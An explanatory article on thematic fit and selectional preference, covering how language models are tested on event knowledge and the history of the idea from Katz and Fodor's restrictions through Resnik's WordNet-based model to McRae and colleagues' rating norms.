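# Thematic fit and selectional preference as tests of what language models know about events

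## What thematic fit is and how it can test a language model

Thematic fit is the degree to which a noun suits a given part in the event that a verb names. For the verb "eat", pizza fits very well as the thing eaten and very badly as the eater. A fork fits badly in both parts but well as the tool. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have measured thematic fit since the 1990s by asking people for ratings. Since the 2000s, computational linguists have used those ratings to test how much a program can learn about events from text alone. The latest programs tested in this way are language models, which underlie today's chatbots and learn by predicting words in very large collections of text. People's judgements of fit seem to rest instead on what is usually called event knowledge, which is what they know about how meals, arrests and other kinds of events usually go, and who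 and what takes part in them.

### Participants and their roles

Take the sentence "People eat pizza with a fork in a restaurant." The word "eat" is the predicate, the word that names the event. "People", "pizza", "a fork" and "a restaurant" each name a participant, and they are the predicate's arguments. (Stricter grammars count only the people and the pizza as arguments and treat the rest as optional extras. Research on thematic fit covers all four.)

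Each argument has a thematic role, which is the part its referent plays in the event. In "People ate the pizza with a fork in a restaurant", the people are the agent, or doer, and the pizza is the patient, the participant that the event affects. The fork is the instrument and the restaurant is the location. A noun that occupies a role is called a role filler. Roles differ from grammatical positions. In "The pizza was eaten by people", the pizza is the subject rather than the object, but it is still the patient.

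Alshemali, Bauer and Marton (2024), in *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation*, also explain the idea with the verb "eat". People and cats fit its agent role, pizza and apples its patient role, forks and knives its instrument role, and restaurants and kitchens its location role. A noun can fit one role well and another badly, so a thematic fit score always applies to a combination of verb, role and noun. One of their sample entries gives pizza as the agent of "eat" a score of 1.3, near the bottom of a scale from 1 to 7. Thematic fit norms are large sets of such entries, each with the average of several people's ratings. The raters answer questions much like this one from *Thematic Fit Bits* (2021): how well does "sword" fit as an instrument of "cut"?

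### Restriction, preference, fit and plausibility

Four ideas sit close together here, and the literature often uses one name for several of them.

A selectional restriction is an all-or-nothing condition that a verb places on an argument. The verb "eat" requires its patient to be edible, so "People eat restaurants" breaks the restriction. Lecture slides by Dan Jurafsky, a linguist at Stanford, give a softer version of this rule, in which the thing eaten *tends* to be edible. Toddlers, for example, do eat crayons.

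A selectional preference is a verb's graded preference for the kinds of thing that fill one of its roles. For the patient of "eat", the preference is high for food, lower for medicine and very low for furniture. Thematic fit applies to individual nouns. In *Thematic fit evaluation*, Sayeed, Greenberg and Demberg (2016) define it as how far a noun satisfies a verb's selectional preference for a role. Pizza fits the patient role of "eat" almost perfectly, a crayon fits poorly, and a restaurant does not fit at all.

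The plausibility of a whole event depends on all its participants together. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how well a complete situation agrees with event knowledge and ordinary knowledge of the world. In its example, someone catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field, and only the person changes. A goalie is intended to be clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. The ball, the hands and the field make the referee more plausible than the hockey player; the verb "catch" alone would not. Similarly, babies fit the role of eater and steak fits the role of food, but "The baby ate the steak" describes an implausible event.

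Many papers do not distinguish these ideas. The literature review in the doctoral thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that researchers who study word pairs such as "eat" and "pizza" have called what they measure plausibility, selectional preference, selectional constraint or thematic fit. So two papers that both report on "plausibility" may have measured different things.

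The distinction between possible and typical events also applies to all four. An event is possible if it could happen, and typical if it is the usual case.

- Impossible: "The pizza ate the man."
- Possible but odd: "The man ate the pizza with a comb."
- Typical: "The man ate the pizza with his hands."

"Impossible" here means impossible without a special context, since a cartoon could show a pizza eating a man. A restriction on the agent of "eat" is enough to rule out the first sentence. No comparable rule separates the other two, because both describe a person using an object to eat food. Recognizing that the comb is strange requires knowledge of events. In tests, language models have been much better at distinguishing possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones.

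### What a language model computes

Language models are a kind of distributional model, which represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs in a large body of text. Unlike other distributional models, a language model takes a context and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could fill a certain place in it. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predict the next word from the words before it. Others, such as Google's BERT, predict a missing word from the words on both sides.

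Suppose a left-to-right model has received "The man ate the" and gives "pizza" a probability of 1 in 32 and "fork" a probability of 1 in 4,096. Such numbers get tiny very quickly, so researchers work with the log probability, the logarithm of the probability. The negative of the log probability is the surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal comes in bits:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

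Here "pizza" has a surprisal of 5 bits and "fork" one of 12. To score a whole sentence one adds up the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

For a model like BERT, researchers hide each word in turn, take its log probability given all the others, and add up these log probabilities.

The sum measures how likely a string of words is, not how likely the event it describes is. Rare words and long sentences lower it whatever the event. It is also affected by reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations* gives the example that a person breathing is far more common in life than a person dying, but less common in print, because people rarely report that someone is breathing. A single log probability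 is therefore weak evidence of event knowledge, so every test uses some kind of comparison.

### Three kinds of test

The oldest kind compares a model's scores with human ratings across many items. The two scales have nothing in common, one running from 1 to 7 and the other down through the negative numbers, so researchers usually compare only the order. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two scores put the same items in the same order. It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. When no items tie, the formula, as PsyTeachR's *Spearman Correlation* sets it out, is

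ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

This example uses invented numbers and is small enough to work by hand. People rate how well five nouns suit the patient role of "eat". Two models, A and B, score the same nouns, and the table gives the resulting ranks.

| Noun | Human rating | Human rank | Rank in A | d² for A | Rank in B | d² for B |
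|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 6.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| apple | 6.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| people | 1.8 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| fork | 1.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| restaurant | 1.1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 6 | | 6 |

With five items, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. For both models, then, ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

The two models get the same score although they perform very differently. Model A puts the two foods on top and misorders only the three inedible items, which people rated almost alike. Model B ranks people as the best thing to eat. Ranks discard the size of the gaps between ratings, so misordering items with nearly equal ratings can lower the score as much as misordering items with very different ones. Sayeed and colleagues also note that extreme differences in human judgement are much easier to model than fine ones, so a list of obvious cases makes any model look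 better. A score of 1 is not a realistic target either. When two groups of raters judged the same 240 items using differently worded questions, their ratings correlated at ρ = 0.75, which Sayeed and colleagues suggest as a possible ceiling for models.

A minimal pair is a simpler comparison between two sentences that differ in one respect, so that any difference in score must come from there. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the sensible sentence the higher probability, and guessing would get half of them right. This avoids the problem of incompatible scales but ignores how large the difference is. Word frequency can still affect the result, since "arrow" may be more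 common than "interview", or the reverse.

One can also ask the model for a rating, as one would ask a person. Alshemali and colleagues give a chatbot a verb, a noun and a role and ask for a number between 0 and 1, or for one of five labels from "Unlikely/Impossible" to "Perfect", which they convert to numbers in steps of 0.25. They then compute ρ between these ratings and the human norms, so the comparison with people can stay the same even though the model's score is obtained differently.

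A model may assign sensible probabilities and still report them badly when asked. Hu and Levy's example is the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can read off the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote the fragment to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its predictions perfectly would produce the same probabilities both ways. The six models they tested, none later than GPT-3.5, did not, and reading off the probabilities generally gave results as good as asking or better. Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found the same for judgements of plausibility when the questions came without worked examples. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad answer to a question is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Researchers often have to ask anyway, because companies that sell access to their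 models may not disclose the probabilities.

### Counting words or representing events

Model B made the kind of mistake a program would make if it counted how often each noun appears near "eat" and ignored the noun's role. People often appear near "eat" as eaters, but forks and restaurants often appear near it too. The program would therefore rate all three as good fits for the verb, and it could not tell the eater from the eaten. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations* illustrates the same problem with "using a fork" and "eating a fork". Both verbs are associated with forks, but a fork is normally the patient only of "use".

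When a model's judgments about who eats what match people's, the match may come from counts of which words go together or from a representation of who does what to whom. Most research on this subject is about which of the two explains the match.

A verb and a noun alone cannot show whether a model knows about events or only which words occur together, because careful counting gives mostly the right answers. If a program counts only the direct objects of "eat", pizza scores high and people score low, as they should. Such counts track human judgement fairly well where there is plenty of text. The thesis cites a 2003 study by Frank Keller and Mirella Lapata in which plain frequencies from the web correlated with plausibility ratings at ρ = 0.6 for common word pairs, and at close to zero for rare ones. A distributional model can handle even rare pairs. Sayeed and colleagues point out that cakes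 and swords seldom appear in the same texts, but swords and knives sometimes do, so a model that places swords near knives can work out that a sword would cut a cake without picturing the event. Both explanations therefore predict high agreement with people on "eat" and "pizza".

Role reversal can help distinguish between the two explanations. It swaps the agent and the patient while keeping the same words, so "The man ate the pizza" becomes "The pizza ate the man". A program that only counts which words appear together must give both sentences the same score, so any preference has to come from word order or grammar. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) built most of their sentence pairs this way in *Event knowledge in large language models*. *Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension* (2025), which describes a computer simulation of how people understand sentences,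 includes a pair with the same verb, "During dinner, the woman eats" and "During dinner, the pizza eats".

A pizza is an easy case because of animacy, the difference between living beings and things. To get it right, a model needs to have learned only that things rarely come right before verbs like "ate". Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, suspect that several earlier successes came from this shortcut. Their own test sentences involve two people. They compare the surprisal of "served" in "which customer the waitress served", where the verb is expected, and "which waitress the customer served", where it is not. Human readers' first responses to the verb are similar in both versions, and the roles seem to take effect a moment later, so a model that barely distinguishes the two at the verb is not obviously unlike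 a person.

Even when both participants are living, a program can pick the more plausible sentence by counting. If it has counted cats as subjects and mice as objects of "ate", it will prefer "The cat ate the mouse" to "The mouse ate the cat". To rule this out, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, use events that are equally plausible in either direction, such as a tiger punching a panther. Comparing the probabilities of the two orders can't test whether a model knows who did what, so they examine its internal representations of the sentences instead. If those representations carry the roles strongly, "The tiger punched the panther" should lie closer to "The panther was punched by the tiger", which describes the same event with different grammar, than to "The panther punched the tiger", which has the same grammar but swaps the roles.

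## From fixed restrictions to graded preferences, 1963 to 1996

Today's tests are based on the idea that a noun can suit a role more or less well. In the 1960s, linguists instead used a rule that a sentence either followed or broke. Over the next thirty years, researchers moved away from this rule, first toward the idea of a preference that a speaker can override and then toward a number that a program can calculate from text.

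### Katz and Fodor's conditions

The classic version of the rule comes from the philosophers Katz and Fodor, in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963). They wanted to explain how speakers work out the possible meanings of a sentence they have never heard. Their theory has a dictionary, which lists every sense of every word, and rules for combining the senses. Each sense carries markers such as (Human), (Male) and (Physical Object), which stand for the parts of meaning that recur across the vocabulary. A verb's entry also states which markers its subject, object and instrument must have. These statements, called selectional restrictions, are Boolean conditions that join markers with "and" and "or".

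Their entry for "hits" gives the verb two senses:

| Sense of "hits" | Subject must be | Object must be | Instrument must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| collides with an impact | a higher animal, an "improper part" or a physical object | a physical object | (no condition) |
| strikes with a blow or missile | a human or a higher animal | a physical object | a physical object |

"The rock hits the ground with a thud" has the colliding sense, and "The man hits the ground with a rock" has the striking one. ("Improper part" is their label for a whole that the language contrasts with its parts.)

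Restrictions like these serve mainly to remove readings. In "The man hits the colorful ball", the dictionary gives "colorful" two senses, brightly coloured and picturesque, and "ball" three senses, a dance, a round object and a cannonball. The picturesque sense applies only to aesthetic objects and social activities, so it can describe the dance but not the round object or the cannonball. This leaves four of the six combinations. "Hits" requires a physical object, which removes the two combinations with the dance. The sentence is left with four readings, because there are two kinds of brightly coloured ball and two ways of hitting each.

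If selection restrictions rule out every reading of an expression, the theory counts it as anomalous. Katz and Fodor's example is "spinster insecticide". As a modifier, "spinster" requires a human noun, and no sense of "insecticide" is human. The theory therefore explains anomaly with the same mechanism it uses to choose between senses.

Katz and Fodor deliberately excluded knowledge of the world from their theory. They compared two shop signs, "Our store sells alligator shoes" and "Our store sells horse shoes". Reading both signs correctly requires knowing that horses wear shoes and alligators don't. Almost any fact can settle some ambiguity in this way, and Katz and Fodor made a party game of it, in which one player supplied an obscure fact and the others had to invent a sentence that it disambiguates. A theory that covered such cases would have to contain everything speakers know about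 the world, and they saw no serious prospect of writing that down.

In 1965, Noam Chomsky moved the conditions that verbs place on nouns into the grammar. In his version, nouns have syntactic features such as animate and abstract, and a verb's entry specifies the features of the nouns around it. "Sincerity may frighten the boy" satisfies the entry for "frighten", but "The boy may frighten sincerity" does not, because the verb needs an animate object. Chomsky treated such a violation as a milder fault than leaving out a required object, and accepted that people can often read the result as a metaphor.

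### Shrimp, green cows and cars that drink

Katz and Fodor wanted to keep the set of markers small, so a new marker had to justify the complexity it added. The linguist James McCawley (1968) objected in *The role of semantics in a grammar*, citing "devein", which applies only to shrimp or prawns, and "diagonalize", which applies only to matrices. Since Katz and Fodor's restrictions can refer only to markers, their theory would need a marker for shrimp and prawns to handle one verb. McCawley thought that any page of a large dictionary would contain more words like these.

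Even where the markers exist, it is hard to find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The computational linguist Philip Resnik gives the example of "blue". Blue things tend to be physical and to have surfaces, but the sky is blue, and so is sea water well below the surface. Resnik (1996), in *Selectional constraints*, also reports a conversation with a five-year-old. When asked whether a cow could be green, the child answered that cows are usually brown or white, but when asked whether an idea could be green, the child said, "No, silly!" A yes-or-no condition on "green" can exclude the idea, but it cannot show that a green cow is odd.

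Metaphor was the other difficulty, and it troubled people building programs. *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English* (Wilks, 1975) describes a system at Stanford that translated short English paragraphs into French with a vocabulary of about 600 words. A grammar that allows only animate subjects for "drink" has to reject "cars drink gasoline", which people understand. Wilks argued that when a sentence breaks a rule, people interpret it anyway and change the rule if they must.

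The program's dictionary entry for "drink" records that the verb prefers an animate agent and a liquid object, and that the action moves the liquid into the agent through an opening in the body. The program builds the competing readings of a sentence and counts how many preferences each one satisfies. In "The big policeman interrogated the crook", "crook" can mean a criminal or a shepherd's staff. "Interrogate" prefers a human object, so the criminal reading satisfies one more preference, and the program keeps it. The program uses the same count to decide that "it" refers to the wine in "I bought the wine, sat on a rock and drank it".

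A preference only affects the choice between possible readings. In "I heard an earthquake singing in the shower", either "I" or "an earthquake" could be the singer, and the program chooses "I" because it prefers animate singers. In "I heard an earthquake sing in the shower", only the earthquake can be the singer, so the program accepts that reading.

This deals with metaphor, but it is only a small step towards degrees of fit. Each preference in the dictionary is still a yes-or-no condition written by hand, and only the number of conditions that a reading meets can vary. A car and a brick fail the animate condition on "drink" equally. Wilks also insisted that preferring the normal case was different from expecting it with some probability, and that the system was not probabilistic.

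### Rules of meaning or inference about the world

Wilks's program needed more than word meanings to translate "The soldiers fired at the women, and we saw several of them fall" into French. French pronouns have gender, so the program had to decide who fell. Either group could fall, so the preferences of "fall" did not help. The program instead used a stored generalization that things that are hit tend to fall. This raises the question of whether a program that needs such generalizations also needs selectional restrictions.

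The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued in 1983 that selectional restrictions are inferences from general knowledge rather than a separate kind of knowledge. People draw these inferences so often, and so predictably, that they have become conventional. On this view, people can reject "She drank the brick" without a dictionary entry because they know how drinking works and what bricks are. Degrees of oddity and one-off cases like "devein" are no longer problems, since knowledge of the world comes in all degrees and at every level of detail.

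In his 1993 doctoral dissertation, *Selection and Information*, Resnik accepted that the inference view matches the evidence better than defining features do. He objected, however, that explaining selection would then have to wait for a much fuller account of how people represent knowledge and reason with it, covering everything from social customs to everyday physics. Katz and Fodor had excluded world knowledge for much the same reason. Resnik appealed to Occam's razor and proposed to find out how far a much smaller theory could go. The only knowledge it uses is which kinds of thing belong to which larger kinds, combined with counts from text.

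### Resnik's model step by step

Counts of individual nouns quickly become too sparse to be useful. Erk, Padó and Padó (2010), in *A Flexible, Corpus-Driven Model of Regular and Inverse Selectional Preferences*, note that "anglicize" has only nine different direct objects in the 100 million words of the British National Corpus. Only "name" occurs more than once, and "word" and "spelling" do not occur at all. A program that counted nouns would therefore score "spelling" the same as "cow". To address this, Resnik counts classes of nouns instead.

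The classes come from WordNet, a large hand-built database that arranges the meanings of English nouns into a hierarchy. For instance, wine falls under beverage, and beverage falls under liquid. A noun belongs to many classes because each of its senses has its own place in the hierarchy and every class contains the ones below it.

The program then collects verbs and their direct objects from text. It cannot tell which sense of a noun the writer meant, so it divides each occurrence equally among all the noun's classes. If "coffee" occurred 12 times as the object of "drink" and belonged to four classes, each class would receive 3. For a verb v and a class c, the estimate is

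P(v, c) = (1/N) Σ freq(v, n) / |classes(n)|

where the sum runs over the nouns n in the class, freq(v, n) is the number of times n occurs as the object of v, |classes(n)| is the number of classes n belongs to, and N is the total number of verb–object pairs.

From these estimates come two sets of probabilities. One describes what objects are like in general, whatever the verb. The other describes the objects of one particular verb. The more the verb changes the picture, the more strongly it selects. Resnik measures the change with relative entropy, a standard quantity from information theory, and calls the result selectional preference strength:

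S(v) = Σ P(c | v, object) × log₂ [ P(c | v, object) / P(c | object) ]

Here is the calculation for "drink", with invented numbers and only three classes.

| Class | P(class given object) | P(class given "drink" and object) | log₂ of the ratio | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beverage | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| person | 0.40 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.15 |
| other object | 0.50 | 0.15 | −1.74 | −0.26 |
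| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.99 |

"Drink" raises the probability that its object is a beverage to 0.80, eight times what it was before. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, and multiplying it by 0.80 gives 2.40. Adding the terms for the other classes brings the total to about 1.99 bits, which is the strength of "drink". This is the information one loses by ignoring the verb when guessing what kind of thing its object is. A verb that didn't change the probabilities would have a strength of 0, the minimum.

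Strength belongs to the verb as a whole. To find out how well one class suits the verb, Resnik divides that class's contribution by the sum and calls the result selectional association:

A(v, c) = P(c | v, object) × log₂ [ P(c | v, object) / P(c | object) ] / S(v)

For beverages this is 2.40 / 1.99, or about 1.21. The share can exceed 1 because classes that fit "drink" poorly have negative associations. These are −0.08 for person and −0.13 for other objects, so the three associations still add up to 1.

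A noun usually belongs to several classes, and the program scores it by the class most strongly associated with the verb. "Coffee" can therefore score highly as an object of "drink" even if the two never occur together in the text.

Because of the division by strength, associations show how classes rank for one verb but are a poor guide for comparing one verb's objects with another's. Suppose that "see" barely changes the class probabilities, giving 0.10 for beverage, 0.45 for person and 0.45 for other objects. Its strength is then about 0.01 bits, and its association with person is about 9.5, far above the 1.21 for "drink" with beverage.

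The strengths look sensible on real text. Resnik used the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, and got 4.38 for "drink", 3.51 for "eat", 0.96 for "find" and 0.72 for "make". "Push" was 2.87, which is surprisingly high for a verb that can take almost any physical object, but 27% of the things pushed in the corpus were buttons, followed by cars at 7%. A condition of Katz and Fodor's kind could specify only that the thing pushed is a physical object, while the counts also reflect what people usually push, or at least what they usually write about pushing.

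### Agreement with human judgements

To compare the model with people, Resnik took ratings that psychologists had gathered for experiments on reading. One set, from V. M. Holmes and colleagues, has 16 verbs, each with a plausible and an implausible object, as in "The mechanic warned the driver" and "The mechanic warned the engine". On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the plausible sentences an average of 4.5 and the implausible ones 2.2. The model's averages also differed in the right direction, 2.69 against 1.45 (associations multiplied by 100), and the difference was statistically significant. These scores for single pairs show where it did well and badly:

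| Verb | Plausible object | Score | Implausible object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write | letter | 7.26 | market | 0.00 |
| read | article | 6.80 | fashion | 0.20 |
| warn | driver | 4.73 | engine | 3.61 |
| answer | request | 4.49 | tragedy | 3.88 |
| expect | visit | 0.59 | mouth | 5.93 |

People preferred the plausible object for 15 of the 16 verbs. The model did so for 11, two of them by a margin of 0.01. Guessing would get about 8. Three of the model's five failures were ties, in which one broad class, such as communication, determined the score of both nouns. "Tragedy" scored well as an object of "answer" because one of its senses is a kind of play, and WordNet places plays under communication. When Resnik picked the right sense of each noun by hand, the model got 13 of the 16.

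The model's mistake with "engine" is more instructive. The usual objects of "warn" are people, who are also physical entities, so the class of entities gets a high association with the verb, and an engine is an entity. The counts don't show that people fit the verb because they are people rather than because they are solid things. Someone who knows what a warning is for would not make this mistake. However, 10 of the 16 plausible objects never occurred with their verbs in the corpus, so the model needed the classes to judge them.

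The other set tests degrees of fit. John Trueswell and colleagues had asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how typical certain events are, such as evidence being examined by someone. Across 27 verb–object pairs, the model's scores had a linear correlation of r = 0.46 with these ratings, accounting for roughly a fifth of their variation. Without the three most extreme points, the correlation falls to 0.37 and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

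Only three of the 27 pairs had a rating below 4, so the test mainly measured fine distinctions among good objects. The model's scores were also compared across verbs, where dividing by strength can distort them. A truck as the object of "see" scored 5.79 and a vase as the object of "break" only 1.02, although people rated them 6.1 and 5.9. Resnik attributed some errors to gaps in WordNet, which at the time listed poultry as an animal but not as a food, lowering the score for "eat poultry". Resnik also accepted Johnson-Laird's point that people who rate a sentence probably imagine the situation and draw inferences from it, which the model cannot do.

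### Verbs that can drop their objects

The more original test used which verbs can drop their objects, and it needed no ratings of fit. English speakers can say "John ate" but not "John brought". Linguists had long suspected that speakers leave out an object when listeners can easily guess it. If strength measures how much a listener can infer about an object from its verb, then verbs that can drop their objects should have higher strength.

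Resnik sorted 34 common verbs by hand into 15 that can drop their objects, such as "eat", "read" and "steal", and 19 that cannot, such as "bring", "find" and "wear". The program then calculated how strongly each verb constrains its objects, separately for three sources: the Brown corpus, transcripts of parents talking to children, and verb–object pairs that volunteers supplied. For the parents' speech, it identified objects using little more than the nearest noun to the right of the verb.

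| Source of the verb–object pairs | Mean strength, object can drop | Mean strength, object cannot drop |
|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus | 2.97 | 1.73 |
| Parents' speech | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| Volunteers | 2.17 | 1.66 |

All three differences were significant, but the two groups overlap. In the Brown figures, "call" has a strength of only 1.52 and can drop its object, while "hang" has a strength of 3.35 and cannot.

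A further experiment measured how often writers leave out the object. In samples of up to 100 uses of each verb from the Brown corpus, "drink" had no object 45% of the time, "sing" 38% and "eat" 32%. These percentages correlated with selection strength at 0.48 when strength was estimated from the Brown corpus, 0.36 when it was estimated from parents' speech and 0.58 when it was estimated from the volunteers' pairs. "Wear", "say" and "pour" select strongly but always had an object in the samples, while no weakly selecting verb often appeared without one. Resnik concluded that strong selection is necessary for leaving out an object but not sufficient. The verb must also describe an ongoing activity when it stands alone, a condition that the experiments did not control for.

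This is better evidence for the model than the ratings are, because the strengths came from counts of which objects verbs take, yet they predicted when speakers can leave the object out. However, it is evidence only about strength, which doesn't show whether a particular noun suits a particular verb.

### Limits of the model

The model can only handle nouns that WordNet contains, and it depends on where WordNet's editors placed them in the hierarchy. Erk and colleagues note that coverage can be a problem even for English. Their later approach drops the hierarchy and scores a new noun by its similarity to nouns already seen with the verb.

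The model also merges the senses of a verb. People play pianos, chess and Hamlet, and all of these objects contribute to one set of probabilities for "play". Resnik merged the senses on purpose because he meant the model as a starting point for explaining how children learn verbs. A child hears words, not senses, and uses the objects to help separate the senses, so a theory that assumed separate senses from the start would be circular. The formulas would work just as well with a separate entry for each sense, if someone supplied them.

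Resnik describes an experiment by Lila Gleitman and Jane Gillette which shows that grammatical positions matter a good deal. Adults tried to guess a missing verb from a mother's remarks to her child. They got 13% right when given only an alphabetical list of the nouns in each remark, 52% when given the grammatical frame with nonsense words in place of the nouns, and 80% when given the frame with the real nouns in their proper positions. Resnik's program counts nouns by position, so it already uses more structure than a count of which words occur together.

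But subject and object are, as Erk and colleagues note, only noisy approximations of agent and patient, because many verbs let the same participant appear in different positions. The butter is the object in "The cook melted the butter" and the subject in "The butter melted." A program that counts subjects of "melt" will find that cooks and butter both suit the position very well, but it cannot record that the cook does the melting and the butter undergoes it.

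## How people's ratings were collected and what they predicted, 1997 to 2001

The ratings that Resnik used, and most of the thematic fit norms that computational linguists use now, came from psychologists who study reading. They disagreed about when readers draw on their knowledge of events. Some thought that readers first work out the grammar and only then consider whether the sentence makes sense. Others thought that readers use both grammar and event knowledge from the start. To test this, they needed numerical ratings of how well a noun suits a role.

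### Crooks, cops and the garden path

A reader who has reached "The crook arrested" can interpret it in two ways. "Arrested" may be the main verb, as in "The crook arrested a burglar", which makes the crook the agent. Or the writer may have left out "who was", as in "The crook arrested by the detective was guilty of taking bribes", which makes the crook the patient. Linguists call "arrested by the detective" a reduced relative clause. This structure is much rarer than a main clause, so readers who expect a main clause are usually right but occasionally have to reinterpret the sentence.

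In the garden-path model, which Lyn Frazier and colleagues developed, the reader's first choice depends only on word categories, such as noun and verb, and on principles that favour simple structures. The reader uses knowledge about crooks and arrests only later, to check that choice and revise it if necessary. In constraint-based models, the reader considers both structures and weighs every available clue at once. Both camps accept that readers eventually use event knowledge, but they disagreed about when, over a span of fractions of a second.

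Early evidence supported the garden-path model. In 1983 Keith Rayner, Marcia Carlson and Frazier tracked people's eyes as they read "The florist sent the flowers was very pleased" and "The performer sent the flowers was very pleased". Performers are more likely than florists to be sent flowers, but on the first pass readers had trouble at "was very pleased" in both sentences. Only total reading times were shorter for the performer sentence.

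Fernanda Ferreira and Charles Clifton made the contrast stronger in 1986 by comparing "The witness examined by the lawyer" with "The evidence examined by the lawyer". Evidence cannot examine anything, so readers could have rejected the main-clause reading as soon as they reached the verb. They did slow down at "examined" after "evidence", apparently because they noticed the poor fit. But at "by the lawyer", the reduced clause slowed them as much as it did with "witness". In later experiments with more strongly biased sentences, an inanimate noun did help immediately, especially when readers could see "by" together with the verb and when the verb's "-ed" form is usually a participle.

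Even these later results could not show that readers use event knowledge early. *Modeling the Influence of Thematic Fit (and Other Constraints)* (McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus, 1998) points out that many languages mark the difference between living and non-living things in their grammar, and that animacy is the kind of feature Chomsky included in his selectional restrictions. Someone who believes that grammar comes first can therefore accept that readers use animacy early and still deny that they use knowledge of arrests. A proper test needs two nouns that are equally animate. Cops and crooks are both human, so a reader who expects cops to make arrests and crooks to be arrested is relying on something more specific than animacy.

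Most earlier studies that held animacy constant had found weak or late effects. Readers might use event knowledge only after a delay, or they might use it immediately but have it outweighed by other clues, such as the rarity of reduced relatives. Both accounts predict that people will read "The crook arrested by the detective" more slowly than the version with "who was", so the only way to tell them apart was to predict how much more slowly, and at which words.

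### Roles as concepts

In 1997 Ken McRae, Todd Ferretti and Liane Amyote proposed that each verb has its own roles, and that a role is a concept much like "bird" or "chair". In traditional theories, by contrast, "agent" is the same role for every verb, with at most a few general features such as being alive. In their theory, people form the concept of someone who arrests from everyday experience of arrests, including ones they only heard about. Its features might include wearing a uniform and having legal authority. A noun's thematic fit is the extent to which its features match those of the role.

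This is a more specific version of Johnson-Laird's view of selectional restrictions, and it too allows for degrees of fit. It also explains why an adjective can change how well a noun fits. A shrewd, heartless gambler is a good agent of "manipulate", while a young, naive gambler is a good patient. The 1997 experiments found that such adjectives can influence how readers interpret an ambiguous sentence.

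In *Visual Arguments*, the psychologist Julie Boland accepts that roles are specific to verbs but objects to putting all this knowledge into the verbs. In Boland's view, "arrest" requires a human or human-like agent, which rules out a dog. A criminal meets the requirement and is merely implausible. The sentence "In my dream, a criminal arrested a clown" is acceptable because the dream changes the facts without changing the language.

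Boland had people listen to sentences while looking at sets of pictures. After verbs that call for a recipient, such as "suggest", listeners began to look at a possible recipient, such as a teenager, about half a second after the verb started. They were less likely to look ahead to a place after verbs like "sleep", even though sleeping has to happen somewhere. In one of the three experiments, how typical the pictured thing was also had an effect. Boland concludes that world knowledge and the verb's grammatical requirements both guide attention, and that the requirements have a privileged status. If that is right, a single rating of fit combines world knowledge and grammatical requirements, which the mind treats differently.

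Rissman and Majid (2019) reviewed research on language and cognition and found strong evidence that people have abstract categories of agent and patient, but no clear evidence that they have one for instrument. People can have these general categories as well as detailed knowledge of individual verbs. For example, they may know what arresters are like and also know that arresters and eaters are both agents.

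### How the raters were asked

To measure fit, McRae and colleagues gave 36 people two questions for each verb. For "arrest", the questions were "How common is it for a ___ to arrest someone?" and "How common is it for a ___ to be arrested by someone?", with the same column of five nouns (crook, cop, guard, police, suspect) in place of each blank. For each noun, people rated how common the event was, from 1 (very uncommon) to 7 (very common).

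They collected ratings for 96 verbs and kept the 40 that had two animate nouns with sharply opposite profiles, one a good agent and poor patient, the other a good patient and poor agent. On average, the good agents scored 6.3 as agents and 2.5 as patients. The good patients scored 2.0 and 6.0. These are some of the pairs:

| Verb | Noun | Rating as agent | Rating as patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrest | cop | 6.7 | 1.6 |
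| arrest | crook | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| serve | waitress | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| serve | customer | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| cure | doctor | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| cure | patient | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| execute | hangman | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| execute | martyr | 2.7 | 4.0 |

When asked "how common" something was, raters seem to have described what a typical event of each kind looks like, and evidently did not estimate its frequency in the real world. Monsters scored 6.4 as agents of "frighten", although they do not exist, and hunters scored 6.9 as agents of "shoot". If the question about hunters had the same form as the printed one, it asked how common it is for them to shoot "someone", and raters must have been thinking of animals such as deer. A theory of roles as concepts would need descriptions of typical events like these.

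A separate group of 120 students at the University of Rochester wrote endings for unfinished sentences, quickly and without trying to be clever, and gave no ratings. Of these, 48 saw beginnings that stopped at the verb ("The crook arrested"), and three groups of 24 saw beginnings that stopped at "by", "the" and "detective" respectively. Later work sometimes treats these students and the raters as one group. Alshemali and colleagues, for example, describe the 120 students as raters who saw sentence fragments.

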